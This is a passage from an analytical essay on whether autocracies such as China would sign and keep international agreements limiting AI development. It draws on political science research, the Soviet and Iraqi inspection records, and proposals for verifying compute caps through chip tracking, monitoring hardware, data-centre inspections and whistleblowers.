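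The critics are probably right that leaders are rarely punished for inconsistency alone. But some of Weeks's argument holds even if they are right. Insiders can remove a ruler whose foreign policy goes badly in some regimes but not in others, and the record of which rulers stay in office after a defeat also suggests this. The question for arms control is whether those insiders would use this power against a ruler who broke an agreement.

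### From threats to promises

There is good reason to think that regime insiders often would not punish a leader for secretly breaking an arms control treaty. They dislike an abandoned threat because it makes the country look weak, but a secret violation can make the country stronger. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built an enormous secret biological weapons programme under Brezhnev. His colleagues could have removed him, as they had removed Khrushchev, but they had no reason to because the leadership as a whole had authorised the programme.

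On the other hand, a treaty can be much more precise than a threat. A leader who has agreed to a numerical cap on training compute has less room for excuses than one who has warned of grave consequences. But a pledge to keep humans in control of weapons leaves nearly as much room for excuses as a vague threat.

Chyzh (2014), *Can you trust a dictator*, provides the most direct evidence on whether autocracies keep the agreements they sign. She separates autocracies by type and examines whether they sign international agreements and comply with them. Most types differ little from democracies on either count. The exception is what she calls bossism, personalist rule exercised through a party. Bosses are more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them, a result she calls remarkably robust.

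It makes sense that the same rulers sign agreements and break them. If nobody at home will hold a ruler to an agreement, he risks little by signing it, so he can sign for prestige or publicity. A democratic leader who expects courts and opponents to enforce the text has reason to read it more carefully.

Chyzh also finds that every type of regime is more likely to sign an agreement with a boss than with a democracy, but less likely to comply with it. One interpretation is that they don't expect the boss to keep his word, so they don't intend to keep theirs. If so, some of the failure in these agreements comes from his partners, including democracies.

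Weeks's theory of insiders doesn't fully explain these results. It holds that officers who rule alone (strongmen) escape punishment just as bosses do, so they should also break more agreements, but Chyzh finds little difference between strongmen and democracies. Studies of compliance can also count only the breaches that somebody has discovered, so secretive governments of every type may be cheating more than the data suggest.

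Still, the finding bears on China more than on most countries. China's ruler has stripped his colleagues of the power to check him while keeping a large and disciplined party, which is close to what Chyzh means by a boss. Kim Jong Un also fits, but Putin fits less well because he has less of a party behind him.

In *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014), Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez measured cooperation more broadly than by treaties, using records of cooperative events between governments from 1990 to 2004. They found that single-party regimes cooperate more than personalist and military ones. They argue that party leaders are more accountable, can't change policy as easily and are less opaque to outsiders. This is compatible with Chyzh's finding that bosses sign the most treaties, because a ruler can sign many treaties and still cooperate little from week to week.

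### Signing as a message to people at home

Some rulers sign agreements they plan to break. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) report that autocracies with a record of violating human rights are more likely than others to join human rights agreements, and that joining has at best a small effect on their behavior.

Hollyer and Rosendorff argue in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture* that rulers who go on torturing people sign the convention to frighten their opponents. Signing increases the risk that a court will punish such a ruler if he loses power. Opponents can see that he has accepted this risk, and conclude that he will do whatever it takes to stay. In the terms of the earlier worked example, he deliberately lowers F, the value of his life after office, to show how hard he will fight to stay in office.

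Breaking most AI limits wouldn't frighten dissidents, who have little reason to fear an unlicensed training run. Breaking a convention against AI mass surveillance might, so the rulers who watch their people most closely could be among the keenest to sign one.

### When signing helps a ruler stay in power

Autocrats also sign agreements that they mostly keep. In a bilateral investment treaty, two governments promise not to seize or unfairly tax the property of each other's investors. Investors can take a government that breaks this promise to an international tribunal. Autocrats sign many of these treaties. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2018), in *Cooperative Autocracies*, count 50 signed by Belarus's Alexander Lukashenko and 49 by Qatar's ruler, compared with 6 by Israel's Benjamin Netanyahu. Autocracies also seem to break them less often. By 2010 the average autocracy had faced less than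 one claim from an investor, while the average democracy had faced almost three.

One explanation is that an investment treaty brings more new money to a dictatorship than to a democracy. A company thinking of building a factory in a democracy already trusts the courts there, so the treaty adds little. In a dictatorship it has no such protection, and access to the treaty's tribunal makes a real difference. Some of the new money goes to the people whose support the ruler needs, through joint ventures or jobs for officials' children, which makes it easier to keep them loyal.

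Arias and colleagues tested whether signing investment treaties helps rulers stay in office, using data on 1,179 leaders from 1960 to 2013 in 143 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In the most autocratic states, a leader who signed a first investment treaty had an estimated 87 percent lower risk of losing office than a similar leader who had signed none. They found no detectable effect in countries that scored 5 or more on a democracy scale running from −10 to 10.

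An effect of that size is hard to believe, since many of these treaties protect very little investment. Causation probably runs partly the other way. Chen and Ye, in *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, argue that autocrats who expect to stay in power longer are readier to sign. But Arias and colleagues still found a similar effect when they left out leaders who lasted less than two years, and when they used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the treaty itself. So the treaties probably do help autocrats survive, but by much less than 87 percent.

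Even a small effect could matter for AI arms control. The personalist ruler in the earlier worked example refused a limit because it raised his coup risk too much. Benefits to the people he depended on would have changed his decision if they had cut that risk by a seventh.

However, investment treaties work because thousands of investors watch how governments treat their property and each can bring a claim. Under AI limits, no company or citizen would have the same incentive to look for a hidden training run, or a tribunal to take the case to.

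Schultz, in *Endogenous Sources of Compliance with Territorial Agreements*, suggests that an agreement can also hold because people act on it, even if the signature means nothing in itself. After two governments settle a border, for instance, farmers and traders may invest in the area because they expect peace, and both governments then have more to lose by reopening the dispute. A cap on compute could work similarly if Chinese AI companies planned their data centres around it and won foreign customers who wanted assurance that it would hold. But this only restrains a ruler who cares about the companies' losses, and one who is willing to discipline his richest entrepreneurs may not.

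### Threats at home and votes at the UN

Studies of treaties in general can't show whether governments treat weapons treaties differently from other treaties. In *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, Risse (2022) measured states' support for arms control by coding 1,178 resolutions on the subject that the UN General Assembly adopted after the Cold War and recording how each state voted.

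Many scholars assume that governments oppose arms control when they feel threatened. This is sometimes called the arms control paradox, because it means that agreements are possible only when nobody needs them. Risse points out that a limit also binds the threatening state, so a threat raises both the benefits and the costs of arms control. He expected the two effects to cancel out on average, and in *External threats and state support for arms control* (2024) he disputes the view that threats always reduce support. In *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (2025), he reports an exception for smaller states that have a major power as a rival. These states are less supportive, presumably because major powers can shape agreements to suit themselves. Rivalry with another major power made no substantial difference to major powers' support.

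This counts somewhat against explaining every refusal by mistrust between great powers, though a government can vote for a General Assembly resolution that it would never accept as a treaty.

Threats at home had a clearer effect. Risse (2025), in *Civil war and state support for conventional arms control*, finds that governments fighting civil wars are more supportive of limits on conventional weapons. Risse thinks this is because the limits mainly make it harder for rebels to get arms. The regime survival argument would predict this finding, which suggests that rulers who fear drone attacks by rebels or plotters could support strict rules on who may buy armed drones or the software that guides them. These rulers would lose nothing as long as the rules exempted governments.

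Risse also finds that democracies support limits on conventional weapons more than other states do, whoever proposes them. But according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, which summarises his results for 1994 to 2016, democracies are more supportive of nuclear limits only when other democracies initiate them, and less supportive when non-democracies do. If governments come to see advanced AI as more like nuclear weapons than conventional ones, a proposal from Beijing could lose support in democracies because it came from a non-democracy.

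### Why a dove may make peace more easily in an autocracy

So far the ruler's own views have hardly come into it. American politicians often say that only Nixon could go to China, meaning that a leader known for hostility to a rival is the one who can make peace with it. The usual explanation is that voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do. When a dove proposes a deal, voters can't tell whether it is a good one or whether he just likes deals. When a hawk proposes the same deal, they assume that it must be worth having. (The pattern has limits, as Kreps, Saunders and Schultz point out in *The Ratification Premium*. If hawks regularly made peace, nobody would go on calling them hawks.)

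Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that hawks' advantage in selling agreements at home disappears in an autocracy. A dictator doesn't need to win over voters, so it matters less whether they trust him and more whether he wants an agreement. Doves want agreements more than hawks do, so Goldfien expects hawks to make peace in democracies and doves to make it in autocracies. He also expects foreign governments to prefer dealing with democratic hawks, who can sell a deal at home, and autocratic doves, who are eager to make one.

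Goldfien tests this on two pairs of leaders. Ronald Reagan had attacked détente for years, and American approval of his Soviet policy surged once he began to negotiate. Jimmy Carter, a dove, had lost support while seeking cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev behaved as Goldfien's theory predicts for a dictator. Before he took power, he told Margaret Thatcher that the arms race had to stop. Once in office, he replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, surrounded himself with people who favoured cooperation, and proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington who advised Gorbachev, recalled that Gorbachev saw no need to explain the full direction of his foreign policy to the public. In 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their medium- and shorter-range ground-launched missiles.

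Anwar Sadat of Egypt went further with less support, continuing his approach to Israel after several ministers and aides resigned over it. Security men broke up student protests against his visit to Jerusalem in November 1977. Sadat valued Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, because he was a hard-liner who could persuade Israelis to return the Sinai peninsula. Just before Israel's parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 percent of Israelis supported them.

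The theory fits both cases well, but Goldfien chose cases in which peace had succeeded, so they can't show how often autocratic doves fail. Sadat could also have had the credibility that Goldfien says a dictator doesn't need, because he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973 and the Egyptian army's early success made him a national hero. Nixon's partner in 1972 was Mao, who is hard to describe as a dove. Goldfien presents his theory as probabilistic, so Mao's case alone doesn't refute it, but a wider comparison might show that hawkish dictators make deals fairly often when they share an enemy with the other side, as Mao did with Nixon.

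### Can insiders stand in for voters?

Weeks argues that insiders in some autocracies hold leaders to account, as voters do in democracies. Goldfien doubts that this extends to making peace, because a hawk's advantage there comes from knowing more than the people who judge him. The insiders of a party or junta know a lot about foreign affairs, and the ruler often gets his information from them. They can judge a deal for themselves, so they learn nothing extra from a hawk's recommendation. As evidence, Goldfien notes that Gorbachev faced powerful insiders and Sadat didn't, yet both were free to act as doves.

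However, insiders may understand an agreement perfectly and still threaten the leader because it takes away their budgets or weapons. In August 1991 Gorbachev's defence minister and the head of the KGB were among those who tried to overthrow him. They acted mainly to stop a treaty that would have loosened Moscow's hold on the Soviet republics, but they also resented the Soviet retreat abroad. In October 1981 Islamist soldiers killed Sadat at a military parade, partly because he had made peace with Israel. A dictator can ignore opposition to a deal for years and still face a coup attempt or assassination partly because of it.

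AI may also be an exception to Goldfien's assumption that insiders are well informed. Generals and party officials have spent their careers learning about missiles and borders. Few of them could say whether a cap on training compute would leave their country behind, and the specialists who could may not be involved in the decision. If so, officials, like voters, would struggle to judge an agreement themselves, and a ruler with a reputation for toughness could reassure them more easily than a known enthusiast for cooperation. This is speculative, but it would make Xi's hard line on other issues less of an obstacle to an AI agreement than Goldfien's theory suggests.

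### What to expect from an AI agreement

This evidence suggests that personalist rulers will sign AI agreements readily, especially vague ones, so their signatures are a poor guide to what they will do. Getting 100 governments to endorse a declaration would be easier than getting five to accept a cap on compute, but more dictators' signatures wouldn't necessarily make the declaration stronger.

Enforcement at home would be weak. A forbidden training run would involve hundreds of engineers and a great deal of electricity, so many people would know about it. In the United States, some of them might go to a journalist or a member of Congress, but in China they could go to prison for that. Insiders might well approve of the breach, as the Soviet leadership did with biological weapons. The best hope of enforcement is probably an agency that gains from the limit, such as the regulators who already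 license chatbots in China. They would have a reason to object if the army or a favoured company tried to ignore it, but they would have to take the complaint to Xi.

The agreement's survival would also depend heavily on the ruler. Xi is 73 and Putin is 74, so a ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would run until both were well into their eighties. To illustrate with invented numbers, a ruler with an 8 percent chance of leaving office each year has about a 43 percent chance of lasting all ten years. If a successor chosen by a functioning party would keep the agreement 70 percent of the time, the agreement has about an 83 percent chance of lasting. If the regime is personalist and the successor would keep it only 40 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 66 percent.

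Democracies aren't obviously better on this point. An American president can't stay in office for ten years, so any long agreement with Washington depends on people who didn't negotiate it. Donald Trump pulled out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after Barack Obama's government made it. A dictator who expects to rule for another decade can at least promise his own behaviour for that long, though nobody can slow him down if he changes his mind. Chen and Ye's argument implies that he will judge an agreement by its long-term value to him.

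Agreements can also outlive the rulers who made them. Egypt has kept its treaty with Israel through Sadat's murder and the fall of his successor, Hosni Mubarak, in 2011. The United States gives Egypt about $1.3 billion a year in military aid, which has given the officers who could have overturned the treaty a steady reason not to. The INF Treaty, which came with no such payment, lasted more than 27 years after Gorbachev's fall, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Putin's Russia of deploying a banned missile.

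An AI agreement with a personalist ruler would therefore be safer if its benefits arrived yearly and went to people likely to outlast him. Requiring both sides to renew it every two or three years would also reduce the other side's losses if he died or reversed himself, but it would give him regular chances to demand more for staying in.

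## Inspections, secrecy and the verification of AI limits

Renewing an agreement every two or three years only helps if each government can verify that the other has kept it. Verification methods range from satellite photographs to inspections inside data centres. More intrusive methods usually catch more cheating, but they also show outsiders things that a government or its leader would rather hide.

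### The transparency-security trade-off

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree to stay equally strong for less money, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments often refuse monitoring because monitoring that can reveal cheating may also reveal weaknesses an enemy can exploit. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. They consider the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete because a government can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections.

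In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might respond by attacking or by arming too. If the first state stays closed, its rival relies on spies and satellites, which have some chance of detecting a secret programme. Opening up to inspectors raises that chance. A deal with inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also reveal so little of military value that the inspecting side would rather keep the deal than attack or race ahead, which sets a maximum. If intelligence alone is not enough to deter cheating and the minimum is higher than the maximum, no monitored deal is possible.

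A much simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a cheater gains 3 if undetected and loses 2 if caught, which happens with probability p. He stays honest as long as 2 × p ≥ 3 × (1 − p), so p must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that the deal is worth 1 to the inspecting side, which could gain e × p by using what its inspectors saw to attack. It keeps the deal as long as e × p ≤ 1. If e is 1.25, openness is safe up to p = 0.8, so a deal is possible with p between 0.6 and 0.8. If e is 2, openness is safe only up to p = 0.5, which is too low to deter cheating, so there is no deal.

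If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the two sides could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Inspections are unnecessary when spies can see enough. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Democracies have things to hide too. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, but Britain refused them because its ministers feared that inspectors would show France how few forces Britain had, and therefore how little its promise to defend France against Germany was worth.

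### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by how easily outsiders can tell their military uses from their civilian ones and by how widely armies and the economy use them, then compared them with the record of arms control. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widespread, a close look is more dangerous for the inspected state, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

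| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space weapons since 1970: almost no agreements |

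Arms control has a "dead zone" where weapons are hard to tell apart from civilian technology and inspections would expose too many other secrets. Anti-satellite weapons moved into it during the 1970s, when spacecraft became able to dock with satellites. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted talks on a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could help in principle but would expose too much about other American activities in space.

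Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up in the dead zone as well. The same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting model, in data centres that look alike. No one can tell what a finished model is for by looking at its file, and further training can adapt a civilian model for military use within weeks. AI is also spreading through armies and economies, and copying a model costs almost nothing.

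This seems right for limits on military uses, such as a ban on software that chooses targets. It is less convincing for a cap on the size of training runs, because if the cap covered everyone, there would be no need to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A cap on only the largest training runs would do much less economic harm, though governments that expect large benefits from AI would still consider the loss significant. Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is also of little help in judging limits on chips, since their list leaves out components such as microprocessors.

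A cap on the size of training runs doesn't solve the problem of wide use, because inspectors checking a run may be in a building that also serves the army, the police and a bank. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest limiting behaviour, which others can observe, rather than possession. But others may observe a violation only after it has done damage.

### What inspectors could reveal at home

Coe and Vaynman's formal model treats each country as a single actor. But they add that the trade-off is worse where the inspected sites play a role in internal security, because inspectors may learn about corruption or dissent that the government wants to hide from its enemies at home. A ruler may therefore tolerate less openness than his country could.

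Inspections could weaken a dictator. Inspectors might learn how his guards work, and a foreign intelligence service could pass this on to plotters. Inspections might also show his officers that a weapon they were counting on doesn't exist or doesn't work. And officials who watch foreigners search government buildings may start to doubt how much control he still has.

The party ruler in the earlier worked example would accept inspections only if they added little to his risk of a coup. He refused a limit if he thought the chance of undetected cheating was above about 24 percent. Suppose he puts it at 30 percent, and inspections in both countries would cut it to 5 percent. Without a deal, his chance of lasting five years is 0.770. If the inspections also raised his risk of a coup by one percentage point, his chance would be 0.774 and he would accept the deal. If they raised it by three points,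 his chance would be 0.756 and he would refuse. The largest increase he would accept is about a point and a half.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The best-documented case of a dictator facing inspectors is Saddam Hussein's, because American forces captured recordings of his meetings with his advisers. The UN ceasefire resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes under inspection, and made sanctions relief conditional on its doing so. Iraq destroyed its weapons that summer. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because its leaders were sure that Iraq still had them.

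Much of the confusion over Iraq's weapons dates from the first weeks of inspections. In a lecture on the Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) explained that Iraq's weapons scientists wanted to declare everything, since programmes with thousands of employees would be impossible to hide. Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law whom Saddam had put in charge, chose to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy hauling nuclear equipment away from a base they had come to inspect. Iraq then got rid of its weapons in secret and, as War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* recounts, did not keep the records that could have proved it.

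*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how both new admissions and continued denial made the UN less likely to lift sanctions on Saddam's Iraq. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which also draws on the captured records, recounts how Saddam finally tried to come clean after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told the inspectors what he knew. Iraq handed over boxes of documents, which it pretended to have found on Kamel's chicken farm. The documents revealed a larger biological weapons programme than the UN had suspected, and Western governments concluded that Iraq was very good at lying.

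Saddam most resisted inspections of the places where he lived and the people who guarded him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the obstructed visits involved such sites. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him, had infiltrated the inspection teams, and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Even a ruler with no weapons programmes to hide would have had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces under those conditions.

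Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that Iraq could have accepted any inspection, however thorough, if it had not faced this trade-off. Until 1995 Iraq was hiding secrets about its past weapons programmes because it feared punishment for them. Saddam also had little reason to believe that openness would be rewarded. The American secretary of state said in 1997 that sanctions should not end just because Iraq had complied on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made his removal official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He let inspectors into his palaces in late 2002, but the United States still invaded the following year.

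His own officials made matters worse. Braut-Hegghammer describes ministers spending hours pleading with their staff to cooperate and insisting the order was genuine. Some people still hid documents and centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or expecting the regime to fall. The dictatorship had punished openness for decades, so people suspected that an order to be open was a trap. Inspectors therefore saw evasive behaviour even after the dictator had decided to cooperate.

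The recordings do not support the common belief that Saddam was bluffing about weapons of mass destruction, whether to deter Iran or to frighten rivals and rebels at home. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence for either motive, and Coe and Vaynman report ample evidence against the Iranian one. Saddam's American interrogator did conclude that he had kept his disarmament ambiguous to deter Iran, after Saddam told him that he feared an Iranian invasion, according to War on the Rocks. Openness did, however, hurt morale among Saddam's officers. When he told his top generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, many were stunned, because they had been counting on them to defend the country.

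An AI agreement could easily produce the same situation. A government that had secretly trained a forbidden model and then deleted it could not prove that no copy survived, since a copy fits on a pocket-sized drive. China would have a version of Kamel's problem from the first day, because some Chinese buyers have bought advanced American chips from smugglers, and an honest count of its chips would give Washington evidence of that. An amnesty for everything in the first declaration would help if the other side could refrain from using the declaration to justify new sanctions.

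### Two or three inspections, or seven

The Soviet Union also kept inspectors out for decades, though more to protect national security than the ruler's personal safety.

In the early 1960s the nuclear powers were trying to ban all tests. Outsiders could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. They first asked for 20 visits a year. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three, believing that American officials had hinted this would be enough. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and neither side would move further.

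The gap between the numbers of inspections the two sides would accept was too small to matter much for detecting cheating, but it mattered in domestic politics. John F. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and many senators already thought he was asking for too little. Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections and the Americans had then made him look foolish. He also wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which might have encouraged an attack. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections weren't needed, and still allowed underground tests.

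Under the INF Treaty of 1987, Soviet and American inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, made short-notice visits for 13 years, and lived beside one of its missile plants.

One change was in the design of the inspections. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. In 1986 they began working on narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Inspections would also end after a set period, which Vaynman and Volpe see as a way to limit how much inspectors could learn.

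According to Coe and Vaynman, memoirs and Politburo records show that Soviet leaders had also come to believe the army was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing that would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power. By then the Soviet Union had thousands of long-range missiles, and American satellites had been photographing them for 25 years, so it had much less weakness to hide than in 1963.

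Both decisions came from a ruling party's leadership, so regime type can't explain the difference between them. Gorbachev's wish for an agreement clearly helped. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make adversaries more willing to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, and the INF Treaty fits this pattern. It also matters who stood to lose from exposure, since inspections in the Soviet Union embarrassed people Gorbachev wanted to weaken, while inspections in Iraq threatened Saddam's own protection.

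### Checking AI from a distance

Methods for checking AI limits must show that a country has accurately described the computing it declares and isn't hiding additional computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification for activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Two of these layers, national intelligence and the testimony of people who work on AI, already exist in some form because they don't need the other side's consent or new technology.

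Satellites can support the first of these. A large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and heavy power supply are hard to hide during construction. A ruler loses little by agreeing to satellite monitoring because he can't prevent it, and the images don't show whether a building serves an army, a police force or a shopping website. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six main layers because the images are less robust. Ten thousand chips draw perhaps 10 to 20 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory, and a government could hide them in a factory or under a military base. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

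Scher and Thiergart prefer to verify limits by tracking AI chips. Very few companies can make advanced ones, so inspectors could record them as they leave the factory, or count those already in data centres and install cameras to check that they stay there. Counting could start immediately. Later, inspectors could estimate each chip's location by having it answer signals from several servers in known places, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far away the chip is. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

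Counting chips shows how many a country has and where they are, but not what they do. The count gives away the location of useful military targets and the army's rough computing power. It would also show how much the state spends on police surveillance, and where. A ruler would probably mind most about the few chips that serve his guards and his own communications. The count could leave out any such chips by ignoring sites with only a few hundred, which is far too few for a large training run.

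### Records, sensors and switches

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre logs its work, and verifiers check that the logged jobs use up nearly all the available chip time, leaving too little for a forbidden training run. The accounts have to be almost complete. If a country had a million AI chips and a forbidden run needed 10,000 of them for a year, verifiers could account for 98 percent of the chips' time and the missing 2 percent would still be enough for two forbidden runs.

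Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that could produce such accounts:

- Security features inside the chips would record what they run. This would leave the smallest margin of error, but today's features are not secure enough against a government that wants to fake the records, and older chips might need replacing.
- Devices attached to the cables would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work. Some versions could work with existing chips.
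- Meters would measure things like power use, and a separate secure cluster would re-run samples of the declared work to check that it was real.

None of the three is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of secure add-on processor, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, could be ready to retrofit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. But they say the vast majority of the approaches they examine need years of research.

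Without strong protection, these layers would expose far more than a count does. Records of what the chips run could identify the army's projects, the names the police are searching for and the questions officials ask their chatbots. Even power meter readings might show when a police data centre is busy, and a foreign intelligence service could match those times to events on the street.

The source of the monitoring hardware is another obstacle. A ruler who relied on American designs would worry about what else they did, and Washington would have the same worry about Chinese devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, over claims that one of its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Baker and colleagues warn that some monitoring tools could also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such use.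 That might reassure a government, but it would reassure a dictator much less if machines guarded his palace, since he would have to trust foreigners not to disable them.

The most promising method for a secretive government may be to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with one another, an approach Scher and Thiergart analyse. Inspectors would check the cables and equipment without seeing any code. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections among themselves and very slow ones to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently join thousands of others in a large training run. The police could therefore go on running their existing models without a special exemption. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would be enough. A government could still secretly rewire a data centre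 after the inspectors left, so the method also needs cameras or repeat visits.

### Inspectors in data centres

Physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables, seal doors and ask why a hall uses more power than its logged workloads should need. In principle, these inspections could begin immediately. They would catch diverted chips and crude false declarations, but an engineer with administrator access could probably hide the purpose of a training run from an inspector looking at the racks.

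The main difficulty in an autocracy is that AI work may share buildings and networks with the security services. China could reduce the problem by moving its largest training runs into dedicated centres with no police or military work. Inspectors could then live next to those centres, as they did beside the missile plants. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would make one part of AI more like nuclear technology, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but which usually sits in isolated facilities. The Soviet precedent suggests that a party-based regime could accept this kind of inspection.

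The evidence from personalist regimes is similar. In 1993 North Korea refused to let international inspectors see two suspected waste sites, saying they were military, and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then let inspectors stay at its Yongbyon reactor complex from 1994 to 2002. Iran, which is neither personalist nor run by a party, accepted detailed monitoring of its nuclear plants in 2015 without giving inspectors easy access to its military bases.

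Undeclared sites are the main problem. If satellites or an informant suggested that a military base or presidential compound contained a hidden computing cluster, inspectors would need some way to check. A good system would let the inspected government cover unrelated equipment, choose the inspectors' route or offer other evidence first. But the ruler would still have to choose between letting foreigners near his own security arrangements and looking guilty.

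### Interviews and whistleblowers

The people who work on a forbidden training run are one of the few sources that can reveal both its existence and its purpose. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, but say their effect depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Scher and Thiergart expect both whistleblowing and interviews to work.

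Expectations that insiders will expose a forbidden AI project may be too optimistic about autocracies. Suppose 300 people know about such a project and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 78 percent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.05 percent, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 14 percent. A government would also choose loyal staff, tell most of them nothing about the project's purpose, and use AI for work that would otherwise require more people.

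People who reveal weapons secrets have good reason to fear punishment. Hussein Kamel, whose disclosures exposed more of Iraq's weapons programs than years of inspections had, returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and was killed within days. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who revealed in 1992 that his country had developed a new family of nerve agents, was jailed while awaiting trial, and prosecutors dropped the case only in 1994. Since 2023 China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security, so an engineer who sent AI training records to a foreign inspectorate would risk a long sentence. Democracies can also be harsh. Israel imprisoned Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he told a British newspaper about its nuclear weapons in 1986.

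A treaty could require each country to pass a law protecting people who report violations, but in an autocracy the courts that apply the law answer to the government being reported. Protection would have to come from abroad and include a secure way to make contact, asylum for the whistleblower and close family, and enough money to start again. Even generous terms may not work. In 2002 the Security Council allowed inspectors to take Iraqi scientists and their families out of the country for interviews, but they never did. Inside Iraq, few scientists agreed to talk without an official or a tape recorder present.

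A ruler would expect coup plotters and foreign intelligence recruiters to use any channel that lets engineers talk to foreigners without the secret police listening. A promise to limit the channel to AI would not convince a ruler who remembered how the CIA used weapons inspections in Iraq for spying.

An authoritarian ruler might like a domestic inspectorate that reported only to him. It would tell him whether the army or a favoured company was ignoring his orders, and it could help him keep an agreement he meant to keep. But it wouldn't help the other government verify his compliance, since he would decide what to pass on.

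Interviews are slightly easier to accept, because the host government knows who is talking and when. They are also less useful, because the people interviewed remain under that government's power and may be afraid to speak freely. They are probably best used to find inconsistencies, by asking a dozen technicians about the same week's work and comparing their answers with the logs. To fake consistent answers, a government would need to rehearse many people, and some of them would make mistakes.

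### Can privacy-preserving methods remove the problem?

The technical layers above could include protections for the inspected side. A sealed device could check the work and send out only a yes or a no. Some chips already have secure areas where two parties can agree on what code runs without seeing each other's data. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that an AI system trusted by both governments could examine a model and report only whether it broke the rules. The sensor at the missile plant was an early version of this idea.

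If such methods worked perfectly, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would largely disappear at declared data centres. The device would serve as the impartial third party that they say could avert the trade-off if both sides trusted it. They also say that a rival may infiltrate the third party, as the CIA did in Iraq, and hardware is vulnerable in the same way. Each government would have to believe that nobody had tampered with the devices during design, manufacture or delivery. Mutual inspection would help, for example if each side could take apart random samples of the devices.

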